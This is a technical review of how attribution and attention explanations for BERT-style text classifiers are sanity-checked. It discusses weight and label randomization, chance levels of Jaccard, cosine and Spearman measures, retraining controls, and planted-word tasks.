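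Using lengths can therefore make an exact gradient seem insensitive to the head. The opposite error can occur with sums, because the average similarity to the trained model is zero even if every random head gives a similarity close to 1 or −1. The similarities are this extreme when all the vectors Jᵢeᵢ point along nearly the same line. A tester should draw many heads and report the spread of the similarities as well as their average.

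Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that attributions are more sensitive in text because positive and negative values cancel in the sum. Cancellation alone doesn't explain this, because the values would cancel in the same way if the gradients didn't change. The average similarity disappears because a random head gives the sum a random sign. Binder and colleagues warn that the test is especially misleading with absolute scores, although their argument concerns ReLU networks.

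### Chance levels

SSIM and HOG compare patterns among neighbouring pixels, so they do not suit text. Text studies mostly use Jaccard overlap, cosine similarity or Spearman correlation. Each has its own chance level, which can also depend on the method for reducing embedding gradients to token scores.

The Jaccard overlap of two sets of tokens is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Zafar and colleagues used it to compare the top 25% of tokens under two models. For a sentence that praises a film as a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", two BERT models fine-tuned from different seeds shared two of their top six tokens, "at" and "yarn", so the overlap was 2/10, or 0.2. The measure ignores order within the top group, so two different rankings of the same six tokens would have scored 1.

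If both sets contain a random share p of the tokens, the expected overlap is about p/(2 − p). This follows from a formula that *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) derives for species that occur in the same places. The chance level is 1/7, or about 0.14, for the top 25% of tokens, 0.05 for the top 10% and 0.33 for the top half, so overlaps at different cut-offs are not comparable. Overlaps for single sentences are also noisy. Two random sets of six tokens out of 24 share at least two nearly half the time, so the overlap of 0.2 above is no evidence of agreement. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), average overlaps between trained models and an untrained one ranged from 0.12, slightly below chance, to 0.28, about twice chance.

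Chung and colleagues subtract the expected overlap from the observed one. The consistency index corrects for chance in another way, and *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) used it to compare sets of medical features. For two sets of k tokens out of d with r in common, it is

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)).

The consistency index averages 0 for random sets and equals 1 for identical ones. If two sets of five tokens out of 20 share two tokens, their Jaccard overlap is 0.25 and their consistency index is 0.2.

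Cosine similarity is the dot product of two score vectors divided by the product of their lengths. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives that it has mean 0 and variance 1/m for independent vectors that point in random directions, where m is the number of entries. For a text of 20 tokens, the standard deviation is therefore 0.22, so a similarity of 0.4 on one such text could easily be chance.

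By contrast, the cosine between two sets of non-negative scores can never fall below 0, as *Domain-based Latent Personal Analysis and its use for impersonation detection* (2020) notes for word frequencies. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) approximates the expected cosine from the means and variances of the entries. If all entries have mean μ and variance v, the approximation becomes μ²/(μ² + v). Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so two independent sets have a cosine of about 0.75. The chance level gets closer to 1 as the scores get flatter, which matters most for nearly flat attention maps.

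Gradient lengths can be an extreme case. If the gradient at every token were pure noise of the same scale in 768 dimensions, all the lengths would be within a few percent of each other, and the maps from two unrelated models would have a cosine of about 0.999. Subtracting each map's mean before computing the cosine gives the Pearson correlation, whose chance level is 0. Binder and colleagues also tried the mean squared difference between maps, after dividing each map by its root mean square. This equals 2 minus twice the uncentered cosine, so it has the same weakness.

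Spearman correlation compares complete rankings. Its chance level is 0 if there are no shared ties, with a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 1). It gives the order of the many unimportant tokens as much weight as the order of the top tokens. Reversing the sign of every score gives a correlation of −1, while the correlation of the absolute values stays at 1. A text study with signed scores should therefore report both correlations, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did.

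| Measure | Unrelated token scores | Average by chance | Standard deviation for one text of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, top 25% | Any, without ties | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Cosine | Normal, mean 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Cosine | Absolute values of the same | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Cosine | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Cosine | Lengths of 768-dimensional noise | 0.999 | Below 0.001 |
| Spearman | Any, without ties | 0 | 0.23 |

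For other scores, a tester can estimate the chance level by shuffling one model's scores among the tokens of each text and recomputing the similarity. Shuffling also removes agreement caused by the input itself, as when a shared input multiplier kept Sundararajan and Taly's correlations near 0.42. To include this agreement in the baseline, the tester can compare two models with different random weights.

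Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative noise does as well on Spearman correlation and squared difference as it does on SSIM, so a low similarity under any of these measures isn't a sign of a good attribution method.

### Padding, special tokens and the explained class

Software usually processes texts in batches and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. The model masks these tokens, so their gradients are zero. They then act like the black pixels of an MNIST digit. If a share z of the positions scores zero under both models and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the Spearman correlation for a long input is about

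3z / (3z + (1 − z)²).

This is 0.86 for z = 0.5, in line with the simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, who found more than 0.8. A sentence of 20 tokens padded to 128 positions would reach 0.99 without any real agreement. The top 25% of those positions is 32 positions, which include all 20 real tokens and 12 tied padding tokens. If the software breaks ties by position, the Jaccard overlap is exactly 1, regardless of how the real tokens rank. Removing the padding before computing any similarity solves both problems.

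BERT also adds a token called [CLS] at the start of every text and one called [SEP] at the end. Many heads use only the final vector of [CLS], and residual connections carry its initial embedding towards that vector, so [CLS] may get a high score under any weights. If [CLS] has a score of 10 under both models and the 19 other tokens have unrelated scores of typical size 1, the cosine is still about 0.84. If [CLS] and [SEP] are always among the top five of 20 tokens, the chance level of the Jaccard overlap rises from 0.15 to 0.34. It is best to report results both with and without special tokens, because removing them can hide a real dependence on them.

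Both attributions should explain the same class. With two classes, the gradient of one class's probability is the exact negative of the other's, so explaining each model's own prediction would reverse the sign of the sums whenever the predictions differ. Zafar and colleagues avoided this by keeping only inputs for which both models predicted the same class. But for signed scores from a random head, discarding the other texts breaks the symmetry between w and −w, so the expected similarity may no longer be zero. It is cleaner to explain the trained model's predicted class in both attributions and keep every text.

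### The retraining control

The retraining control shows how much agreement to expect between models that have both learned the task. In Zafar and colleagues' version, both models start from the same pretrained encoder, and only the layers above it start from different random weights. The two models predicted the same class for 88% to 98% of test inputs, depending on the dataset and encoder.

Models that agree on predictions can still disagree on attributions. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the French text encoder CamemBERT 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces. The random seed set the initial weights of the head, the order of the training texts and the units temporarily switched off during training. Accuracy stayed between 93.1% and 96.6%. For one short news text, LRP scores from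 different models correlated at only 0.12 to 0.18, depending on which models the team included. For another text, the correlation was 0.34 to 0.47. The explanations for two of the models emphasized punctuation and conjunctions, while those for a third emphasized political actors such as parties and the government. The team also trained a logistic regression on 19 text features. Its training always reaches the same solution, so its retraining control is exactly 1, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

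The control also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, built ten-word sentences in which the name "John" or "James" determined the class. Across 100 equally accurate models, LRP scores agreed almost perfectly and singled out the name. When a random word replaced "James", that class no longer had a marker, and agreement on its sentences fell to about 0.7, where random explanations would have given about 0. The remaining agreement seems to come partly from position, because words at the start and end of the sentence had some of the highest average scores. High agreement after retraining therefore does not prove that the attributions point to meaningful words.

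These values are higher than pairwise correlations would be, because Loncour and colleagues compared each model with the average of the others, and averaging cancels much of the noise. If each model's scores consist of a shared pattern plus independent noise, a pairwise correlation of ρ becomes about √ρ under this measure. Their 0.7 would then correspond to about 0.49 between pairs of models. A retraining control is useful only if it uses the same measure and reduction as the randomization test.

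Agreement may be low after retraining because the models use different words, which is plausible when several words in a review support the same class, or because the attribution method is noisy. For methods that sample at random, such as SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP, running the method twice on the same model shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

### Tasks in which the right attribution must move

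Neither chance nor retraining shows whether the correct attribution should have changed at all. Yona and Greenfeld describe the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses. They propose to measure the effect of training on an image x by averaging over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S is the attribution, Mₜ is the model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and the last factor is the probability that the image came from task t. A small difference on one familiar task is therefore not enough to reject a method.

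In one experiment, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability 0.5 and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's map, although the two are similar when the task is to recognize digits. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both to 99% accuracy. For the same image, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted whichever object the network was trained to identify.

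Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass it on such tasks. They support this with example maps but no similarity scores. Still, using two tasks on the same images is a strong design because the input stays the same while the correct answer changes.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues built a similar task for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They added artificial words to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real reviews and comments, so that the words determined the label. One word was enough in the simplest version, while in the harder versions the label also depended on whether a second word was present or on the order of the two. Models trained on the extended data labelled new texts of this kind almost perfectly, while models trained on the original data labelled only 50% correctly. The planted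 words were therefore the correct attribution only for models trained on the extended data.

In BERT, ranking tokens by gradient length put the planted words at the top with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine settings and 0.87 in the worst. Ranking by the mean of the gradient's entries reached only 0.34 to 0.46, and ranking by the Input×Gradient sum reached 0.29 to 0.59. In an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, the Input×Gradient sum was perfect for single planted words, while gradient length often failed. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are unreliable, but the differences here are large.

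The length worked best in BERT, although the derivation above predicts that its ranking can survive a random head. A token score that survives that test does not necessarily miss the words a model relies on. A stricter check would also compute attributions for the same texts with the model trained on the original data. If the planted word ranks high there too, it stands out for some reason other than its effect on the label.

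### Reading an invented result

Suppose a tester fine-tunes BERT to classify film reviews, then replaces the head's weights with random ones. The tester runs both versions on 500 sentences of 20 tokens each, without padding or special tokens, and selects the 25% of tokens in each sentence with the longest embedding gradients. The two versions' selections have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.45. A second model, fine-tuned from a different seed, has an average overlap of 0.60 with the first fine-tuned model.

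The chance level is 0.15. With a standard deviation of 0.12 per sentence, a chance average over 500 sentences would differ from it by only about 0.005, so 0.45 is far above chance. The upper limit should be 0.60, the agreement between two trained models, rather than 1. On the scale from chance to this retraining control, the random head keeps (0.45 − 0.15)/(0.60 − 0.15), or two thirds, of the agreement. Counted in tokens, the trained model shares about 3.1 of its top five with the random-head model and 3.75 with the retrained one, against 1.25 by chance, which makes the fraction 74%. Because the fraction depends on the measure, it is safer to report "most of the agreement" than an exact percentage.

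The loss of agreement suggests that the head has some effect on the top tokens. The encoder can account for the rest, so the tester should not conclude that the gradient ignores the model. Repeating the test with several random heads would show whether 0.45 is typical. Restoring the encoder to its pretrained weights would then show how much of the ranking comes from fine-tuning. If the retraining control had been 0.47 instead of 0.60, replacing the head would have changed the top tokens barely more than a new seed does, and the test could not have detected an effect of the trained head.

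## Weight and label randomization on text classifiers

Two studies from 2021 ran weight randomization tests on transformer text classifiers and reached opposite conclusions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that attributions changed as soon as they randomized the output layer, and concluded that attributions are more sensitive to the weights in text than in images. Zafar and colleagues found that gradient attributions from a trained model were about as similar to those from a model with a random head as to those from a second trained model. The results most likely differ because the first team kept the signs of the token scores, while the second mostly discarded them. The "untrained" models in the second study had also kept much of what they had learned.

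### Integrated Gradients on BERT and Inception

Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. They then randomized the output layer, the pooler (a small layer between the encoder and the output layer) and the twelve encoder blocks, working cumulatively from the top down. At each of the 14 steps, they made ten random draws and compared the Integrated Gradients scores with the original ones. They tested the method with the input multiplier and without it, in which case it returns only the averaged gradient. The median cosine similarity was close to zero for both versions. The scores also differed from the originals in Euclidean distance from the first step on.

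Their main example is the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie". With the multiplier, the number printed beside it, apparently the sum of the token scores, was 4.3 for the trained model. After randomization it was between −0.8 and 0.4, and negative at nine of the 14 steps.

For images, the team randomized an Inception network in the same order. From the third step on, the maps made without the input multiplier looked random, while those made with it still showed the outlines of the photograph. The SSIM was almost twice as high with the multiplier as without it. The team also tried eight methods without the multiplier. All those that leave the gradient's backward pass unaltered were sensitive to the weights, as was DeepLIFT.

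Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons why the multiplier matters less in text. Embedding dimensions have no visible pattern comparable to the outline of an object, and positive and negative products cancel when they are summed into a token score. They recommend comparing attributions with and without the multiplier, which takes little compute and is worth doing on any kind of data.

### Text and images on the same measure

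The conclusion that text is more sensitive comes from comparing SSIM for images with cosine similarity for text, and these measures have no common scale. SSIM can stay high because both maps contain local patterns from the same photograph, whereas the cosine of signed scores drops as soon as some signs reverse.

Spearman correlation is the only similarity measure that the team reports for both images and text, and by this measure text was no more sensitive than images. For Inception, the correlation fell to nearly zero once the last layer was randomized and stayed there, with or without the multiplier. For BERT, the median correlation was also close to zero.

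The correlations for text varied more between draws, as expected with short inputs. The film sentence has seven tokens, including [CLS], and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of seven items has a standard deviation of 0.41. The median of ten such correlations has a standard error of about 0.15, so a median near zero does not rule out a modest similarity. Correlations between Inception maps vary far less because each map has tens of thousands of pixels. The team saw similar patterns when it averaged some measures over ten inputs, but ten is still a small sample.

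A random output layer also gives signed scores a random sign, so the median would be near zero even if the order of importance never changed. The output layer stays random throughout the cascade, so this applies at every step. The medians therefore can't show whether the attributions depend on the encoder blocks. To test that, one could compare absolute scores, or randomize the blocks and keep the trained output layer.

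Kokhlikyan and colleagues also report infidelity, a measure of how well an attribution predicts the effect of small changes to the input. For an attribution Φ and a random perturbation I, it is

E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

and lower values are better. On BERT, infidelity stayed low or fell during the cascade, which the team took as a sign that the explanations were more trustworthy. On Inception, the average with the multiplier went from 2.8 to 0.06 when only the output layer was random, then rose as high as 12.7 million as more blocks followed. The team suggests that randomization made the network less smooth.

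The scale of the output could produce the same pattern. Multiplying f by a constant c multiplies the attribution by c and infidelity by c². A network with a small, flat output therefore gets a low infidelity even if the explanation is no better. For the film sentence, infidelity fell to about 10⁻¹⁴ once nearly all of BERT's blocks were random, which suggests the output hardly responded to the perturbations. Dividing infidelity by the variance of the output changes would remove this effect.

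The team stopped the cascade at the lowest encoder block and never randomized the embedding layer. Even the last model in the cascade used the trained word vectors, so it had the same input multipliers as the trained model. The experiment does not show how much the attributions depend on the learned word vectors.

### Trained, retrained and random heads

Zafar and colleagues used a much larger sample. Their four datasets were financial news headlines with three sentiment classes, SST2, longer film reviews from IMDB, and short biographies labeled with one of 28 professions. They combined each dataset with four encoders: BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and a smaller "distilled" version of each. The head averaged the token vectors before applying its two layers. Test accuracy ranged from 82% to 95%.

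For each of the 16 combinations, they compared a trained model with two others. One was retrained with only the random seed changed. The other, the "untrained" model, kept the trained model's encoder but had a new random head. They computed attributions for 1,000 test texts and compared the top 25% of tokens, using only texts for which both models predicted the same class. For the three gradient-based methods, they scored each token by the length of its attribution vector. KernelSHAP already gives one number per token.

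| Method | Overlap with the retrained model | Overlap with the random-head model | Combinations in which the two differ by at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 of 16 |

The overlaps are mean Jaccard similarities, with a chance level of about 0.14. An overlap of 0.69 means the two models share roughly 82% of their top tokens. Using the top 10% instead of the top 25% gave similar counts in the last column. In one example, a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, the two sets of eight top tokens were identical and included the comma, the full stop, "down" and "nokia".

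Zafar and colleagues expected a much larger overlap between two trained models than between a trained model and the untrained, random-head model. But their comparison favours the random-head model, because its encoder was always at least as close to the first model's as the retrained model's was. Depending on validation accuracy, they fine-tuned either none of the encoder or its last two layers. If they fine-tuned none, all three models had exactly the same encoder. If they fine-tuned two, the retrained model had its own version of those layers, while the random-head model kept the first model's.

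The overlap between two trained models is also well below 1, although they made the same prediction for the vast majority of texts. Zafar and colleagues suspect this is because text is redundant, so each model can rely on different words. Loncour and colleagues later compared a classifier that separates astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts with one that separates news from opinion, and found that the explanations differed significantly in stability. They attribute this to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary, but the texts also differed in length and language.

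### What a model with a random head still knows

Another possible reason for the large overlaps is that most of the "untrained" models could separate positive from negative reviews. With two equally common classes, random guesses should be right about half the time. The four random-head models had accuracies of 21%, 22%, 30% and 80% on SST2, and 27%, 51%, 20% and 46% on IMDB. Swapping the class names would turn an accuracy of 20% into 80%. Six of the eight models would therefore be at least 70% accurate, five of them only after this swap.

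The follow-up study, *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), gives an even clearer case with models trained to distinguish promotional from neutral Wikipedia articles. DistilRoBERTa with a random head reached 94% accuracy, almost the same as the fully trained model. Five other random heads gave 6%, 28%, 29%, 49% and 71%. Since 71% of the articles belong to one class, a model that always predicts the same class would get 71% or 29%. The model that scored 6% can't be doing this, and must instead separate the two classes almost as well as the trained model but with the labels swapped.

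These accuracies fit the idea that fine-tuning aligns the encoder's output with the direction that separates the classes. Almost any random head would then respond to that direction, with either a positive or a negative sign. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the large overlaps are not evidence against gradient attributions.

The same point affects the second finding of the earlier study, which comes from its token-removal test. In the random-head version of BERT on SST2, Zafar and colleagues had to remove 42% of the tokens when they used the gradient and 26% with KernelSHAP, against 49% in random order. Most of the other combinations showed the same pattern. (The exceptions include the gradient and SmoothGrad for BERT on financial headlines, Integrated Gradients for BERT on IMDB, and one IMDB model that always predicted the same class. The tables show this last model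 as RoBERTa, though the text names DistilBERT.)

Attributions on an untrained model did better than random ones, as they should. A model with a random head still computes some function of the text, and a good attribution method should find the tokens that change its output. Zafar and colleagues count this result as a failure, but their practical advice is still sound. They recommend measuring fidelity on an untrained model too before treating high fidelity as evidence about what a model has learned.

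KernelSHAP seems to be the only method that clearly passed, but this may be because its scores are signed. The removal test drops tokens from the highest score downwards, which implies that the rankings kept the signs of KernelSHAP's scores. If a random head reverses the classes, words that supported a class now count against it and drop out of the top 25%. On SST2, the three reversed models had KernelSHAP overlaps of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.14 with the trained models, while the model with 80% accuracy had 0.33. This pattern is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

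The IMDB model that always predicted one class had a KernelSHAP overlap of 0.85 with its trained counterpart, compared with 0.50 between two trained models. Perhaps its output still rose and fell with the review's sentiment, as the trained model's did, but never enough to change the predicted class. Without this case, the average KernelSHAP overlap is 0.66 for retrained models and 0.25 for random-head models.

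KernelSHAP might also pass if the signs of its scores were ignored. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods which score features by removing them reliably pass cascading randomization on image and tabular models. Ranking the KernelSHAP scores by absolute value would show how much the text result depends on signs.

Keeping only texts with matching predictions causes a further problem when a head reverses the classes. *More Than Words* lists IMDB models with the same accuracies as the earlier study's, so they are probably the same models. If they are, the overlap for DistilBERT comes from fewer than 200 of the 1,000 texts, because its trained and random-head versions agreed on only 18% of texts. A reversed classifier also behaves unusually on those texts.

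### Reconciling the two studies

The number of randomized layers cannot explain most of the disagreement. Kokhlikyan and colleagues' attributions changed at the first step of their cascade, when they had randomized only the output layer, which is less than Zafar and colleagues replaced. The similarity measures are also an unlikely cause, because each result is clear relative to its own chance level. The median cosine was near its chance level of 0, while the Jaccard overlap for the gradient was 0.69, well above its chance level of 0.14.

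The main remaining candidate for explaining the different results is how each team reduced attributions to a single score per token. Both teams tested Integrated Gradients, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues used signed sums and Zafar and colleagues used vector lengths. One would expect these results from the two scores even if both teams had used the same models.

Other differences may contribute. The standard BERT classifier uses the final [CLS] vector, whereas Zafar and colleagues averaged over all tokens. They fine-tuned at most two encoder layers, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues used a library's default settings, which normally update the whole encoder. Zafar and colleagues drew only one random head per combination, so some of their individual values could change a lot with another draw.

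One experiment could separate these causes. A tester would fine-tune several BERT models on SST2, compute Integrated Gradients vectors for 1,000 sentences, and save the vectors before reducing them to token scores. The tester would then repeat this with 20 random heads, with the head and encoder blocks randomized together, and with the embedding table randomized as well. The tester would also randomize the blocks while keeping the trained head. Every reduction and similarity measure can use the same saved vectors, so adding more measures or reductions would take little extra computation.

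| Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With a random head, signed sums change but their absolute values stay similar | Random signs |
| With a random head, the absolute sums change too, but the lengths stay similar | Cancellation between embedding dimensions depends on the head |
| Lengths change only when the encoder blocks are random | The trained encoder determines the lengths |
| Lengths stay similar until the embedding table is random | The word vectors determine the lengths |
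| Jaccard and Spearman disagree about the same scores | The choice of measure |

It would also help to report how well each random head separates the classes, whether its accuracy is above or below chance. A head with 20% accuracy, for example, should count as informative.

A limited search found no replication of either weight test on newer encoders from 2024 to 2026, and no study that randomized the embedding layer of a text classifier. Zafar and colleagues suggested randomizing the pretrained part of the model as future work. Later work, notably by Bogaert and colleagues and by Loncour and colleagues, has extended the retraining comparison, but with LRP, which neither 2021 study used on text.

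### Sentences instead of tokens

*More Than Words* repeated the tests with whole sentences as the features, because a few large features might give more stable explanations than hundreds of tokens. The study used the same four encoders on IMDB reviews, medical abstracts in five classes and the Wikipedia articles. For KernelSHAP, the team removed whole sentences from the text and computed one score for each.

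Using sentences instead of tokens increased the median Jaccard overlap between two trained models by 5 to 22 percentage points for all encoders on IMDB and the medical abstracts. For BERT on IMDB, the top sentences were the same for both models in 53% of reviews, while the top tokens were never the same. On Wikipedia, agreement fell by 4 to 25 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from lower sampling noise, because KernelSHAP results on the same model were also more repeatable with sentences than with tokens.

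Against the random-head model, overlap was lower with sentences than with tokens in 10 of 12 cases, which Zafar and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. Much of this difference could be due to different levels of chance overlap. A medical abstract has eight sentences on average, so the top 25% is two sentences. Two random pairs out of eight have no sentence in common 54% of the time, which makes the median overlap 0. With a few hundred tokens, the median for random sets is about 14 points. Overlap would therefore be about 14 points lower with sentences even if all the attributions were random. On IMDB and the medical abstracts, it was 5 to 17 points lower in six of eight cases and higher in the other two. Wikipedia articles average 117 sentences, so this explanation doesn't apply to them, and their overlap was 6 to 44 points lower with sentences.

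The token results for BERT on IMDB also support the idea that random heads reverse KernelSHAP's signs. In 8% of reviews, the trained and random-head models shared none of their top 25% of tokens. For a review of average length, about 230 words, this is practically impossible if the two rankings are unrelated, but it can easily happen if one is roughly the reverse of the other. The random-head model's accuracy of 27%, well below the 50% expected by chance, is consistent with such a reversal.

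With Integrated Gradients, agreement between trained models again improved in most cases, but overlap with the random-head model rose in 10 of 12 cases instead of falling. Sentence length may be responsible. The token-level fidelity values for IMDB almost match those that the earlier study reported for vector lengths, so the token scores were probably vector lengths again. If the team added these positive numbers within each sentence, long sentences would get high scores under any weights, and overlap would tend to rise in both comparisons. Dividing each sentence's score by its number of tokens would test this.

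### Shuffled labels

There is much less evidence from label randomization on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained a second BERT model on shuffled SST2 labels. Shown side by side, its Integrated Gradients highlights look quite different from the original model's, but infidelity barely changed. On MNIST, they found that for a model trained on random labels, maps with the input multiplier still showed the digit, while maps without it looked random.

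The text result is a visual comparison without a similarity score or a retraining control. Retraining with a new seed may by itself change many of the highlights. For BERT on SST2, Zafar and colleagues found an overlap of 0.53 between the Integrated Gradients attributions of two properly trained models, so about three in ten of the top tokens differed. A label randomization test on text would have to show a larger change than this, measured in the same way.

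Two models may also give high attribution scores to the same positions for reasons unrelated to the labels. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on artificial sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset consisted only of full stops and commas, another of distinct punctuation marks, and a third of "table", "the" and full stops. There was no general pattern to learn, so accuracy on new sequences stayed at chance. For each of six attribution methods, they trained ten models from different seeds and recorded the position of the token with the highest score.

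If a method had no preference for certain positions, its top token would fall equally often in each of the 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured the deviation from this uniform distribution with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the plain gradient, the distance was between 0.39 and 0.53 on BERT. On ModernBERT, it ranged from 0.05 for the distinct punctuation marks to 0.66 for full stops and commas, where the gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients had smaller maximum distances, 0.23 on BERT and 0.16 on ModernBERT. For every combination of model, method and dataset, noise alone could not explain the differences between seeds.

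This experiment shows that attributions can have strong patterns in models that have learned nothing general about the labels, though it was not a label randomization test, because no true labels existed for comparison. Kamp and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to the methods, since different methods disagreed about the same model. That inference is uncertain because the gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things, and the model's output may really have been most sensitive to small changes at the first position. Two faithfulness measures based on deleting tokens were close to zero for every method, so they could not resolve this uncertainty.

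A label test should therefore use a baseline that includes position preferences. The tester can compare, token by token, the true-label model's scores on one text with the shuffled-label model's scores on another text of the same length. Any similarity comes from position, because the texts have different words. Similarity on the same text is evidence of shared word preferences only if it is higher than this baseline.

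### Planted words

Shuffling labels on text also fails to show which tokens should gain or lose importance. Bastings and colleagues solved this by planting artificial words in copies of real texts and using a known rule to link those words to the labels. The copies added 20% to each of the three original datasets, which were SST2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments in which 9% were toxic.

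Training on the enlarged data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so the resulting model was still a realistic classifier. For two-word rules, the team also inserted single planted words into other texts without changing the labels, so the model could not treat one word alone as a reliable signal.

Signed Integrated Gradients sums changed immediately when Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized BERT's output layer, but in the study by Bastings and colleagues, the precision of such sums on BERT depended heavily on the baseline. When a single word was planted in SST2 texts, the sums ranked it first in 29% of texts with a baseline of zeros, 71% with BERT's mask token and 79% with the padding token. When two words were planted in a fixed order, the sums found only 14% of them with the padding baseline. These figures are for attributions of the class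 score before its conversion to a probability. Gradient length barely changed in the random-head test but was far more precise than these sums on BERT. Passing the weight test was thus a poor guide to whether a token score would find the words that mattered, although the two results come from different models.

With the zero baseline, Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision on BERT as Input×Gradient in all nine settings. Layer normalization could explain this. If the path from the baseline scales the vectors that enter the first normalization, then f(αx) = f(x) for any α above 0, apart from a tiny stabilizing term. Differentiating with respect to x gives

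∇f(αx) = ∇f(x)/α.

The gradient changes in size along the path but keeps its direction, so averaging it does not change the ranking of the tokens. More steps would not change the ranking either, and Bastings and colleagues found that increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. The two methods gave different results in the LSTM, which has no such normalization in its standard form.

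LIME masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. With 3,000 masked copies of each text, it ranked a single planted word first in at least 98% of cases on BERT. For rules with two words, its precision was between 0.59 and 0.88, so testing it only on single-word rules would have overestimated its performance.

The procedure has limits. The planted words are new to the vocabulary, so the model learns their embeddings only during fine-tuning, which may make them stand out. Each rule also depends on one or two words, while the evidence in a real review is usually spread over many. Bastings and colleagues tested only binary classification in English.

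A planted word can also improve the label randomization test. The tester would train a second model on the same enlarged dataset, with the artificial words in the same places, but give each copied review its original label. The words would appear equally often in both training sets but would help predict the label only in the first. A good attribution method should therefore rank them at the top for the first model and not for the second. Giving the copied reviews random labels would be a mistake, because the second model could learn that labels are less reliable when a planted word is present. The word would then affect the model's predictions, and a high attribution score for it would be correct.

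## Testing attention weights as explanations

A transformer computes attention weights for every input, so using them as attributions takes little extra computation. A large weight from the [CLS] token to the word "dull" may suggest that the model relied on that word. Researchers have tested this idea with two kinds of experiment that readers often confuse. A weight randomization test replaces the model's learned parameters with random values and measures how the attention weights change. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) instead changed the attention weights and measured how the model's output changed.

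### From attention weights to a map

Each attention layer computes several matrices of weights in parallel. The usual name for them is attention heads, although they have nothing to do with the classifier head. One such matrix is

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where the rows of Q and K are the tokens' query and key vectors and d is the length of each vector. The softmax turns row i into the weights with which token i draws on all tokens.

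The simplest explanation is raw attention, usually the [CLS] row of the attention matrix A in the last block, averaged over heads. By that depth, each token's vector contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on the position of "dull" may not reflect the word "dull" itself.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Let Aₗ be the attention in block l, averaged over attention heads. They add the identity matrix I for the residual connection and rescale, then multiply the blocks together. For 12 blocks this gives

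Bₗ = ½I + ½Aₗ and R = B₁₂B₁₁⋯B₂B₁.

The [CLS] row of R is the explanation. For each input token, it gives the sum, over all paths from that token to the final [CLS] vector, of the product of the attention weights along the path. Rollout omits the value vectors, the fully connected layers and normalization.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-block transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The Spearman correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention in the last block and 0.71 for rollout. The correlation with input gradients was 0.46 for raw attention and 0.54 for rollout. On a distilled BERT fine-tuned for film reviews, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.09 and 0.13, respectively, so the good result on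 the small model may not extend to ordinary classifiers.

Gradient-weighted attention brings in the output. It replaces Bₗ with

Gₗ = I + meanₕ(∇A ⊙ A)⁺,

where ∇A holds the derivative of one class's score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative values to zero, and the mean runs over attention heads. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use a version in which relevance scores from a variant of LRP take the place of A.

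### What a random classifier head leaves unchanged

The model computes all its attention weights before the classifier head runs, so randomizing the head leaves raw attention and rollout exactly the same. Randomizing the parts of the last block that come after its attention weights, including the value vectors and the fully connected layers, also changes nothing. In the base version of BERT, these parts hold about 83% of the last block's parameters. A tester who randomizes the model in a cascade from the top could replace all of them and still get a similarity of 1.

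For the same reason, neither explanation can distinguish between classes. Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout gives the same result for an input whichever class is being explained. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, both classes get the same map. In a film review, "great" and "dull" may both get high scores, with no plus or minus sign to show that they affect the prediction in opposite directions.

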